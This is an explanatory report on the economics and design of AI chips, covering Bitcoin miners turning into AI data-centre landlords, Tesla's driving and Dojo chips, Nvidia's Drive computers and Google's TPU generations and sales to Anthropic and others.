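These teams had learned from mining how to pack a chip with identical circuits, run it at very low voltage and get it through a foundry quickly, all of which was useful for AI. But a mining chip needs hardly any software, and its buyers compare little more than price, speed and power. An AI chip also needs a memory system and software that can run many different networks, and most of its potential customers already have programs written for CUDA.

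A company that designs mining chips can mine with them itself. Magaki and colleagues found that most of the firms designing mining ASICs had stopped selling them and ran them in their own data centres. Bitmain and Canaan also had no comparable use for unsold AI chips.

### What a mining site offers

A large Bitcoin mine already has a contract for a lot of electricity, a high-voltage connection, and substations that bring the voltage down to a usable level. AI companies find these the hardest things to get quickly. The mine also has land, often with room to expand. Much of the rest can't be reused for AI, because mining requires so little of a building. Each guess a mining machine makes is independent of all others, so a miner loses only time in a power cut. The machines exchange very little data, and fans can cool them. BitFury built a 20-megawatt mine in the Republic of Georgia in less than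 a month.

An AI operator has to add fast networks, liquid cooling for the newest GPUs, and backup power, since an interruption to training can wipe out work already done. This takes far longer than a month. CoreWeave had contracted 590 megawatts from Core Scientific by early 2025, and in November 2026 it was paying rent on 485 of them, according to *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026). Core Scientific was testing about 100 more, and the rest should be ready by early 2027.

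Core Scientific has about $4.3 billion of long-term debt, or about $7 million for each of CoreWeave's 590 megawatts. This is only a rough guide to the cost of conversion, because some of the debt may be for other sites and customers sometimes pay for part of the building work.

A site's GPUs cost much more than its rent. At CoreWeave's 2024 average of 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, a megawatt supports about 700 GPUs, which would cost $28 million at $40,000 each. CoreWeave pays Core Scientific only about $1.4 million per megawatt a year. If the chips had to wait a year for electricity, they would lose about $8 million in value, since the price of 16-bit performance falls by 30% a year. A buyer who expects the delay can order the chips later, but then has nothing to rent out in the meantime. Either way, a site that is ready a year sooner is worth much more than its rent.

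### Miners as landlords and cloud companies

Core Scientific has moved furthest into AI. Its AI revenue comes from colocation, meaning it rents out space and power and the tenant brings the chips. The 2025 figures below are from the company's third- and fourth-quarter results, and the 2026 figures are from Ehsan.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Colocation | Colocation's share | Bitcoin mining for itself |
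|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $81.1 million | $15 million | 18% | $57.4 million |
| October–December 2025 | $79.8 million | $31.3 million | 39% | $42.2 million |
| July–September 2026 | $232.9 million | $215.4 million | 92% | $12.3 million |

Management expects to stop mining altogether by the end of 2026. Rent is steadier than mining income, which depends on the price of bitcoin and on how many other machines are guessing. It also leaves more money over. In the latest quarter, Core Scientific's operating earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation were 57% of revenue, up from 25% three months earlier. (Its net profit of $1.18 billion came from a change in the value of its warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, and has nothing to do with running data centres.)

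CoreWeave is currently the only tenant paying Core Scientific for AI capacity, so CoreWeave's heavy borrowing is a risk for Core Scientific too. AMD will be the next tenant, under 15-year agreements for about 530 megawatts that Core Scientific (2026) valued at over $14 billion, or nearly $1.8 million per megawatt a year. ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026) lists five sites in Texas, Georgia, Oklahoma and Alabama. Two should open in the first half of 2027 and all five by the end of 2028, almost two and a half years after the announcement. Investors aren't convinced, and Core Scientific's shares fell by more than 10% on each of two successive days around its November results, to well under half their highest price of the past year.

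TeraWulf has also become mainly a landlord. Leases for AI and other high-performance computing brought in about 83% of its $76 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). Mining revenue fell 69.5% from a year earlier.

IREN took on more risk by buying GPUs itself and renting them out as a cloud service, as CoreWeave does. In November 2025 it announced a five-year contract with Microsoft worth about $9.7 billion, for GPUs using 200 megawatts. That is $9.7 million per megawatt a year, more than five times what AMD will pay Core Scientific. But IREN also agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of GPUs and other equipment for the contract. Unlike a landlord, it bears the risk that this equipment will be worth little when the contract ends. NewsBTC's *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud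 Sales Nearly Triple* (2026) reports that cloud revenue rose from $71 million to $200 million in the latest quarter, while mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million.

Other miners are also moving into AI. CleanSpark has signed an AI lease worth $6.6 billion, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026), which names American Bitcoin and BitFuFu among the few listed companies that still focus on mining.

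## Car computers: Tesla's driving chips and Nvidia's Drive

Car chips have become a real business, but their makers have mostly borrowed from designs that the phone, games and data-centre markets had already paid for. Cars had looked like a much better market for AI chips than cryptocurrency mining, because a car that steers itself runs neural networks whenever it moves, and people buy tens of millions of new cars a year. In March 2022 Nvidia told investors that cars might one day be a $300 billion market for its products, as large as its estimate for data-centre chips and systems.

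### What a car needs from its computer

A driving computer runs a trained neural network on images from the car's cameras. *The architectural implications of autonomous driving* (Lin et al., 2018) puts the limit for the whole process at 100 milliseconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about three metres. A data-centre chip often works more efficiently by collecting many inputs and processing them together, but a driving computer has too little time for that. Tesla's cars have eight cameras that each record 36 frames a second. If the chip collected 32 frames, four from each camera, the oldest would be 83 milliseconds old before the calculation began.

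The computer also drains the battery that moves the car. If an electric car in city traffic uses 5 kilowatts for driving, a 100-watt computer shortens its range by about 2% and a 500-watt one by about 9%.

For safety, the chip must also pass the car industry's stress tests for heat, cold and ageing, and the car must stay under control if a part fails. A car may stay on the road for 15 years, while the neural networks it runs keep growing. Tesla sold its 2019 computer as powerful enough for full self-driving, but in January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that owners who had paid for that software would need a newer computer.

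Training in a data centre has almost opposite requirements. Taking a second to process one image is fine, as long as the chips get through billions of them. A chip can be excellent in a car without the 16-bit arithmetic, large fast memory and quick links that training needs.

### Tesla's computer of 2019

Tesla formed its own chip team in February 2016 because it saw no suitable product on the market, according to WikiChip's *FSD Chip* (FSD stands for Full Self-Driving). From October 2016, its cars used a version of Nvidia's Drive PX 2 computer. Musk considered Nvidia's hardware too general for Tesla's needs, DVHardware reported. Pete Bannon, who had come from Apple's chip group to lead the hardware work, wanted cheaper chips so that every car could have a spare, according to Cadence.

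Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues described Tesla's driving chip at the Hot Chips conference in 2019. They had set a limit of 40 watts per chip and 100 watts for the whole computer, which also had to fit into existing cars. They designed the neural-network accelerator themselves and used proven designs from other companies for most of the rest, including the CPUs and a small GPU. ARM had developed those CPU cores and that GPU mainly for phones, so phone sales had funded part of the technology in Tesla's chip.

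Borrowing these parts saved time. The team took 14 months to get from the first architecture to a design ready for the factory. Testing, revising and qualifying the chip took longer, and the first cars with it shipped in March 2019, three years after the team formed.

Samsung made the chip in Texas on a mature 14 nm process. It has an area of 260 square millimetres, 6 billion transistors and two neural-network accelerators. Each accelerator is a grid of 96 × 96 units that multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add up the products. The columns handle 96 positions in the image and the rows 96 different filters, so the chip uses every number it fetches 96 times. With 2 billion cycles a second, the peak speed is

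96 × 96 units × 2 operations × 2 billion = 36.9 trillion operations per second

That makes about 74 trillion per chip and 147 trillion for the two chips in a car, which Tesla rounds down to 144 trillion. Multiplying and adding made up 99.7% of the operations in Tesla's example network. To keep the rest from slowing the chip down, the designers added separate circuits for rounding and for combining neighbouring values.

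Each accelerator also has 32 megabytes of on-chip memory, from which it reads 384 bytes per cycle, or 768 gigabytes a second. The chip's main memory supplies only 68 gigabytes a second. This design works well for a network with a few tens of millions of 8-bit weights, which can stay on the chip, but not for a large language model.

Talpes, Das Sarma and colleagues (2020) report in *Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self Driving Computer* that the computer processes up to 2,300 frames a second, 21 times as many as the Nvidia-based one before it. It uses 72 watts, up from 57, and the accelerators use 15 of the 72. It costs 80% as much as its predecessor, according to McLellan (2019) in *HOT CHIPS*. Performance therefore rose about 17-fold per watt and 26-fold per dollar.

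These gains somewhat overstate the advantage of Tesla's design. The older computer had a Pascal GPU from 2016, which lacked tensor cores and which Nvidia had already replaced. Nvidia's *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* pointed instead to the company's Pegasus computer, which did 320 trillion operations a second. But Pegasus used about 500 watts, far more than Tesla's cars could spare, and Tesla's computer was about three times as fast per watt. The two chips in Tesla's computer also normally do the same work, since each plans the car's next move independently and a safety processor checks that the plans agree. If the duplicated work is counted only once, the computer processes about 1,150 frames a second, still four times what the cameras deliver.

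### Enough cars to pay for a chip

Bannon said that the 20% saving per car was paying for the chip's development. How many cars that took depends on two figures Tesla hasn't published:

cars needed = development cost ÷ saving per car

If the old computer cost $1,000 and development cost $150 million, Tesla saved $200 per car and had to sell 750,000 cars to recover the development cost. It delivered about 305,000 from April to December 2019 and 500,000 in 2020, so it would have broken even around the end of 2020. If development had cost twice as much, Tesla would have broken even in late 2021.

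By the end of 2022, shortly before Tesla began to switch to its next computer, it had delivered about 3 million cars with about 6 million of these chips. That is far more than the break-even model requires for a chip with a large speed advantage. On the same assumptions, a carmaker that sells 100,000 cars a year would have needed more than seven years to reach that break-even volume, so it has good reason to buy from Nvidia or another supplier. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Tesla also had much tighter cost limits than the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise because it shipped so many cars.

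Together, those 6 million chips can do as many 8-bit operations per second as about 700,000 A100s. Almost none of this adds to the computing power available for training, because the chips sit in separate cars, connected at best by a mobile network. Tesla trained its networks on Nvidia's hardware. In 2021 it had a cluster of 5,760 A100s. Nvidia said the cluster was processing about a million ten-second clips from Tesla's cars, totalling 1.5 petabytes.

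### Dojo

Tesla wanted to replace those GPUs too. In August 2021 it presented Dojo, a training computer built around its own D1 chip. TSMC made the D1, which had a peak of 362 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, slightly more than the A100. Tesla joined 25 D1s into one large tile with very fast links. The D1 kept its working data in about 440 megabytes of memory on the chip, with HBM only in separate cards at the edge of the system. This extended the approach of the car chip, which was also designed to use main memory as little as possible.

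SemiAnalysis thought Dojo would succeed because Tesla's image networks used GPUs inefficiently during training and Nvidia was increasingly optimising its chips for transformers. But driving software has since moved towards larger networks that are more like language models, which probably helped Nvidia and made Dojo's small memory more of a problem. In August 2025 Tesla disbanded the Dojo team, and Bannon left. Musk called Dojo's planned second generation "an evolutionary dead end" and said Tesla would concentrate on its AI5 and AI6 chips.

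Musk revived the Dojo project in January 2026, according to Wccftech's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out*. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* describes a November 2026 roadmap that includes D3, a third-generation chip made of several dies with stacks of HBM. D3 will therefore be much more like the GPUs that Dojo was meant to replace. Tesla apparently wants to use it in space.

### AI5 and AI6

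Tesla's current cars use AI4, which Samsung makes. AI5 was supposed to follow in the second half of 2025, but its design went to the factories only in April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Samsung and TSMC will each make a slightly different version because they translate the design into silicon differently.

| Chip | Manufacturer | Volume production | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4 | Samsung, 7 nm class | since 2023 | cars |
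| AI5 | Samsung, 2 nm; TSMC, 3 nm | 2027 | robots and training clusters |
| AI6 | Samsung, 2 nm | 2028 to 2030, depending on the report | robots and training clusters |

Musk's claims for AI5's speed range from 10 to 40 times that of AI4. The range is wide mainly because the top figure multiplies an eightfold gain in raw computing power by a fivefold gain from better-suited circuits, as 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) explains. Wccftech puts AI5's peak at about 2,500 trillion operations a second, comparable to the Nvidia H100's peak of about 2,000 trillion at 8 bits.

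*Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports that Musk also expects two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products in cars and robots, at perhaps 10% of the cost. Nvidia's current gross margin could account for most of that saving, since a buyer who could get its chips at cost would pay only about 25% of the price. AI5 would then have to be 60% cheaper to make than Nvidia's chip, which seems possible for a smaller die with ordinary low-power memory in place of HBM. That memory is slower, though, which would hurt AI5's performance when generating text. Nobody can test these claims until the chip is in production.

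AI5 is no longer mainly a car chip. In November 2026 Musk said that the first AI5 chips would go into Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots and its training clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw Computing Power*, 2026). Asked when cars would get it, he replied that they would stay on AI4, which was "enough to solve superhuman driving" (Faisal, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*, 2026). *Tesla Pushes AI5 Chip Through Design Review as Musk Maps AI6–AI8* (Particle.news) reports that Tesla removed the GPU and image processor found in its earlier chips and expects AI5 to use 250 to 800 watts, depending on the application.

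For AI6, too, robots and training computers come before cars, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026). Samsung will make the chip under a $16.5 billion contract. Tesla had planned an intermediate chip for cars, AI4.5, but cancelled it in early December 2026, according to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. The main reason was that its memory was too slow. Ten days earlier, Musk had said high memory prices would force a cut from 32 to 24 gigabytes. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) adds that Tesla is now studying how to adapt AI5 and AI6 for cars, which may require extra safeguards.

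Tesla's chip team began with a chip for cars and now designs chips for data centres. Tesla still earns most of its revenue from cars, so car buyers are in effect helping to fund an AI accelerator. They got a useful chip in 2019 and another in 2023, and are still waiting for a third, which may never reach them.

### Nvidia's Drive computers

Nvidia has sold driving computers under the Drive name since 2015. The GPU in each generation came from a design that Nvidia also sold to gamers or data centres:

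| Drive computer | In use from | GPU design | Other products with that design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX | 2015 | Maxwell | gaming cards, 2014 |
| PX 2 | 2016 | Pascal | P100 and gaming cards, 2016 |
| Xavier | 2018 | Volta | V100, 2017 |
| Orin | 2022 | Ampere | A100 and gaming cards, 2020 |
| Thor | 2025 | Blackwell | B200, 2024 |

Nvidia reused GPU technology in its Drive computers. Tensor cores, for example, appeared in the V100, a data-centre GPU, a year before Xavier. Pegasus used GPUs more directly, pairing each of its two Xavier chips with a separate one. Nvidia developed some parts for cars, such as camera interfaces, safety circuits and Xavier's small fixed-function accelerators for neural networks, but it didn't use those accelerators in its data-centre GPUs.

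In January 2018 Nvidia said that Xavier had taken four years and $2 billion of research and development. Its automotive revenue over roughly the same four years was about $1.5 billion, much of it from chips for dashboard screens. The $2 billion probably includes work on the Volta GPU, because it would otherwise be a third of Nvidia's research spending in those years. Either way, automotive revenue couldn't have covered the development of Xavier by then, let alone that of the V100.

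### Mobileye: high volume, but no data-centre chip

Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells far more driving chips than Tesla makes. It shipped about 29 million EyeQ systems in 2024, at around $50 each, mostly to warn drivers and brake in emergencies. Mobileye has not turned these chips into a data-centre product, which suggests that high volume alone is not enough to do so.

Intel, which bought Mobileye for $15.3 billion in 2017, badly needed a competitor to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. But in December 2019 it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, a start-up that already designed data-centre chips for training and inference. Mobileye's EyeQ chips were too small and specialised to be of much use in data centres. The EyeQ6 High, one of its newer chips, does 34 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a sixtieth of the H100's speed. Mobileye rents computing power from Amazon to develop its software.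 If Tesla installs AI5 in its training clusters as planned, it will have moved a car chip into data centres, which Mobileye never did.

### How much money came from cars

Nvidia's automotive revenue includes dashboard chips and development work as well as driving computers. Even so, it has been a small part of the total:

| Fiscal year | Automotive revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
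| 2016 | $0.32 billion | $5.0 billion | 6.4% |
| 2018 | $0.56 billion | $9.7 billion | 5.7% |
| 2020 | $0.70 billion | $10.9 billion | 6.4% |
| 2022 | $0.57 billion | $26.9 billion | 2.1% |
| 2024 | $1.09 billion | $60.9 billion | 1.8% |
| 2026 | $2.35 billion | $215.9 billion | 1.1% |

In fiscal 2020, when automotive sales still made up more than 6% of Nvidia's revenue, they would have earned about $430 million in gross profit at the company's average gross margin. That equals 15% of Nvidia's research budget for the year, and the car business had to cover its own development costs first.

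Nvidia no longer reports automotive revenue separately from the rest of Edge Computing. Automotive revenue was $592 million in the quarter to October 2025, and according to secwatch.observer, Edge Computing as a whole grew 42% over the following year. If automotive revenue grew at the same rate, it is now about $0.8 billion a quarter, or 0.7% of Nvidia's total revenue.

Nvidia's nearer-term forecast for cars was quite good. In March 2022 it expected $11 billion of automotive revenue over six years from contracts it had already won, and by January 2026 it had earned about $6 billion in four years. Nvidia and most others misjudged the size of the data-centre market. Nvidia is still very far from the $300 billion it hoped to reach with cars one day, while its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in one quarter of 2026.

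Nvidia's automotive revenue also excludes the chips that carmakers buy for training, which Nvidia counts as data-centre sales. In May 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had helped Tesla expand its training cluster to 35,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, those GPUs would have cost about $1 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia's automotive revenue in fiscal 2024. Kress expected the car industry to be the largest group of data-centre customers outside the cloud and internet companies that year, worth several billion dollars. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, was $115 billion.

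## Google's TPU: a chip built for neural networks, first for its owner and then for sale

Google designed the TPU for neural networks from the start. Nvidia had funded its GPUs by selling them for video games. Google had no such earlier market for the TPU, but its own services needed enough computing to justify the cost. Since 2025 Google has also been selling TPUs to other companies, including some of Nvidia's largest customers.

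### Three minutes of voice search

Google's engineers discussed special hardware as early as 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that could have used it could run almost for free on spare servers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013. The engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech, Google would need twice as much data-centre capacity. This would have been very expensive with CPUs.

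The 2013 estimate was based on a hypothetical scenario rather than on how much people actually talked to their phones. In a blog post that AIwire (2017) quotes, Jouppi wrote that the need for a new chip had emerged about six years earlier, so the worry about costs probably predates the estimate.

Google bought ordinary GPUs for training and rushed to build its own chip for inference, aiming for ten times a GPU's performance per dollar. The team first tried FPGAs, which are rewirable chips, but found them too slow compared with GPUs. It then designed the TPU, had it made and installed it in data centres within 15 months. By comparison, Tesla's first driving chip took three years from the founding of the team to the first cars.

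The team simplified the design to meet the short schedule. The TPU sits on a card that fits into a server's disk slot, and the server's CPU sends it instructions, so the chip needs no circuits for fetching them. The team also left out hardware for skipping zeros, along with most power-saving features, so at 10% load the TPU still used 88% of the power it used at full load.

The TPU caused fewer software problems than most new chips because developers didn't have to rewrite their programs for it. Google's developers wrote their networks in TensorFlow, the company's own programming framework, usually in 100 to 1,500 lines, and the same programs could run on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs.

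### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

Engineers call the TPU's grid of multiplying units a systolic array because numbers pass from unit to unit in a steady rhythm, like a heartbeat. Suppose a 2 × 2 array multiplies two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8), by a matrix of weights with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Each unit holds one weight. The first number of each input enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one cycle later. In each cycle, a unit multiplies the number coming from the left by its weight and adds the sum coming from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input number to the right.

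| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | – |
| 3 | – | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The finished sums leave the bottom row: 23 and 34 for the first input, 31 and 46 for the second. The one-cycle delay makes the 6 reach the bottom-left unit at the same time as the 5 from the unit above. The array starts on the second input before finishing the first, so a long stream of inputs keeps all four units busy almost all the time.

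The first TPU has a 256 × 256 array, which takes in 256 numbers per cycle and uses each of them 256 times. Every unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and the chip runs at 700 MHz, or 700 million cycles a second:

256 × 256 units × 2 operations × 700 million = 91.75 trillion operations per second

Google rounds this to 92 trillion. These are operations on 8-bit whole numbers, so they don't count as FLOP. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

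Supplying the array with weights is harder. The array holds 65,536 weights of one byte each, and the TPU's main memory delivers 34 billion bytes a second, so a new set takes about 1.9 microseconds, or 1,350 cycles, to arrive. The array processes one input per cycle, so it stays busy only if it uses each set of weights for at least 1,350 inputs. One of Google's main networks processed 200 inputs at a time, which limited the array to about 15% of its peak speed, and in practice it reached 13%.

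A larger array would not have helped. One of Google's networks used matrices of 600 × 600 weights, which the 256 × 256 array handles in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds. A 512 × 512 array would need only four pieces, but each would take four times as long to load, raising the total to 32 microseconds. On average, about two-thirds of the larger array would hold no useful weights.

### Fifteen to thirty times faster than what?

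Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two other chips in Google's data centres in 2015, Intel's 18-core Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. They tested the chips on six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's work. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every output of a layer depends on every input to it. Two were LSTMs, which process text or speech step by step, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which are common in image recognition. In July 2016, MLPs accounted for 61% of TPU use, LSTMs for 29% and CNNs for only 5%.

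| Network | Speed on the TPU (trillion operations a second) | GPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| MLP1 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| LSTM0 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| LSTM1 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CNN0 | 86.0 | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| CNN1 | 14.1 | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average, weighted by use | – | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU was therefore about 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, which is where Google's "15X – 30X" comes from. These are averages, and the speedup varied widely between networks. The TPU was no faster than the GPU on LSTM1, where it spent most of its time waiting for weights. It reached 93% of its peak speed on CNN0, because that network uses the same weights at every position in an image.

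The lead in performance per watt was larger, at 83 times the CPU and 29 times the GPU. These figures exclude the host server's power; including it reduces the lead to 34 times the CPU and 16 times the GPU. Google kept its chip prices secret and used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. The TPU probably met its target of a tenfold gain over GPUs, but outsiders can't check this.

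Several choices in the comparison worked against the CPU and GPU. The most important was the number format, because the TPU used 8-bit whole numbers while the CPU ran the same networks with floating-point numbers. When Google's engineers adapted one network to 8 bits on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six networks would cut the TPU's lead in speed from 29 times to about 8 times, and its lead in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, depending on how the networks are averaged.

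The choice of the K80 also favoured the TPU. The K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, and Google switched off its "Boost" mode because the servers would have needed more power and cooling. On LSTM1, Boost mode made the K80 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times as much power. Google excluded Nvidia's Maxwell GPUs because their memory lacked the error protection it required. Nvidia's P40, which came out too late for the comparison, had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The TPU's peak was about twice as high, and about 6.5 times as high per watt of rated power.

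Google's requirement for quick answers hurt the GPU too. For MLP0, the developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet this limit, the GPU had to process inputs in small groups and reached only 37% of its highest speed, while the TPU reached 80%. Without the limit, the TPU's lead on this network would have fallen from 17 times to about 8. A search company did need fast answers, though, and the TPU's design suits that need. The Next Platform's *Google Rounds Out Insight into TPU Architecture and Inference* quotes the engineers as saying that a time limit is much easier to meet with one processor than with the K80's 13.

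The TPU was also held back by slow memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that it would have been about three times as fast on average with the K80's type of memory. The comparison between the two chips fairly reflects the choice Google faced in 2015, but it is much less useful for judging how well a TPU performs against a GPU designed for neural networks.

### From inference to training

The first TPU could not train networks, because training makes many tiny corrections to the weights and 8-bit whole numbers are too coarse to record them. The second generation, in 2017, added support for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google's software already used for storage. Bfloat16 covers the same range as 32-bit floating point but has only two to three significant decimal digits. Google also replaced the first chip's slow memory with HBM, which made reading weights about 20 times as fast.

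The new chip had two arrays of 128 × 128 units, so its peak was 2 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 700 million, or 46 trillion FLOP/s. That is half the first TPU's figure, but each operation uses longer numbers and is good enough for training. The table uses Google's published specifications and leaves out some smaller versions:

| Generation | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Chips in the largest pod |
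|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 0.7 | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 0.9 | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 1.2 | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 95 | 2.8 | 8,960 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 918 | 32 | 1.6 | 256 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 7.4 | 9,216 |

The TPU's peak speed grew about 50-fold in eight years, or 63% a year, almost the same rate that Del Sozzo's team found for Nvidia. In 2017 the TPU v2 had little more than a third of the V100's peak speed, but Ironwood's is slightly higher than the B200's 2,250 trillion operations a second. The two companies' designs are also much more alike than the K80 and the first TPU were, because Nvidia's chips gained matrix units and the TPU gained floating-point arithmetic and fast memory.

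A pod is a group of TPUs linked directly to one another. Google connects nearby chips with copper cables and more distant ones with optical links. An ordinary optical network converts the light to an electrical signal and back at each switch. CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026) explains that Google's switches save power by using tiny mirrors to steer the light towards the receiving server instead. Google can also turn the mirrors to bypass failed machines, which is useful in a pod of several thousand chips.

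A full Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, each with a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total of 42.5 × 10^18. This total is the basis for the "over 40 exaFLOPS" in Metavert's *Google Cloud vs Oracle Cloud*. The 16-bit peak is half as high.

Google split its eighth-generation TPU into two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, according to TMTPost's *甲骨文将于2027年在云平台提供谷歌TPU*. Training benefits most from faster arithmetic, while text generation often depends more on memory bandwidth. But Google must pay to design both chips, an expense that only a company with very large orders can justify. Its first TPU, in 2015, was for inference alone. Google then built chips that did both jobs, and it now has enough demand for each to make separate chips.

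### From in-house chip to product

Google began renting out TPUs by the hour through its cloud in 2018, keeping the hardware in its data centres. It now also supplies complete TPU systems to other companies' sites. Google develops the chips with Broadcom, a US chip company, and Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC manufactures them.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is the largest known outside customer. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. In April 2026 it signed a further agreement with Google and Broadcom, which it called its "most significant compute commitment to date" (Anthropic, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the agreement covers 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

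An early version of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale included a five-year lease of TPU capacity for $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The figure had risen to $161.2 billion by the time Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October 2026. That is about $32 billion a year, or 7.5% of what Nvidia's data-centre business earns at its current pace.

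Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reaches a much larger figure of roughly $400 billion by adding two other items from the prospectus to the $161.2 billion, which is the only amount that is definitely both committed and for TPUs. One is $114.5 billion of commitments to Google Cloud, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of this is for TPUs. The other is $125–150 billion that Anthropic estimates it could spend on TPUs between 2028 and 2031 but hasn't committed to spending.

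Broadcom is lending Anthropic part of the money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If a note ran for five years, Anthropic would owe $1.56 for each dollar of rent it covered. The debt can also convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest.

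Other companies have also taken on debt and risk to get TPUs to customers. A company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google has promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, compared with $6.5 billion the previous September, as Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*. If AI demand falls, Google and Broadcom could lose sales and also lose money on these guarantees. Nvidia supports its customers in similar ways, so Google may have had little choice.

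Chen (2026) reports in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* that Google is also trying to win over cloud companies that have so far relied on Nvidia. On 27 October 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it would offer TPUs in its cloud. It will be the first large cloud company besides Google to do so. The service will start in 2027 and grow over several years, but the companies haven't disclosed its capacity or prices, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Parekh reports that Oracle is buying the chips and will offer the 8t and the 8i, mainly to large customers it shares with Google.

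OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, according to Parekh's summary of a report by The Information. The terms are unknown. OpenAI rented some TPUs from Google in 2025 but then said it had no plans to use them. It is now looking for an engineer to lead adapting its best models to TPUs, for both training and inference. Google's own developers avoided most of this work in 2015 because they already used TensorFlow. Jensen Huang wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had also committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia's servers through 2030.

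Google hasn't published its revenue from TPUs. Its cloud revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and Google called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to this growth. Even if all of the roughly $15.6 billion increase had come from TPU systems, it would equal only 14% of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, stressed that customers get more than a chip, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. A TPU system also includes software and networking, which makes its price hard to compare with that of a single GPU.

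### What a TPU costs

Kurian has cited 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference. These figures most likely compare the eighth generation with Ironwood, so they don't show how TPUs compare with Nvidia's GPUs. Google also sets its own cloud prices, so it can improve price-performance by charging less. For example, a chip that is 1.8 times as fast at two-thirds of the price has 2.7 times the price-performance, but engineering accounts for only part of that gain.

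In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100. The two chips have almost the same peak speed, so nearly all of the difference comes from the price. At $26,000 for an H100, the ratio implies that Google paid about $4,100 for each v6e.

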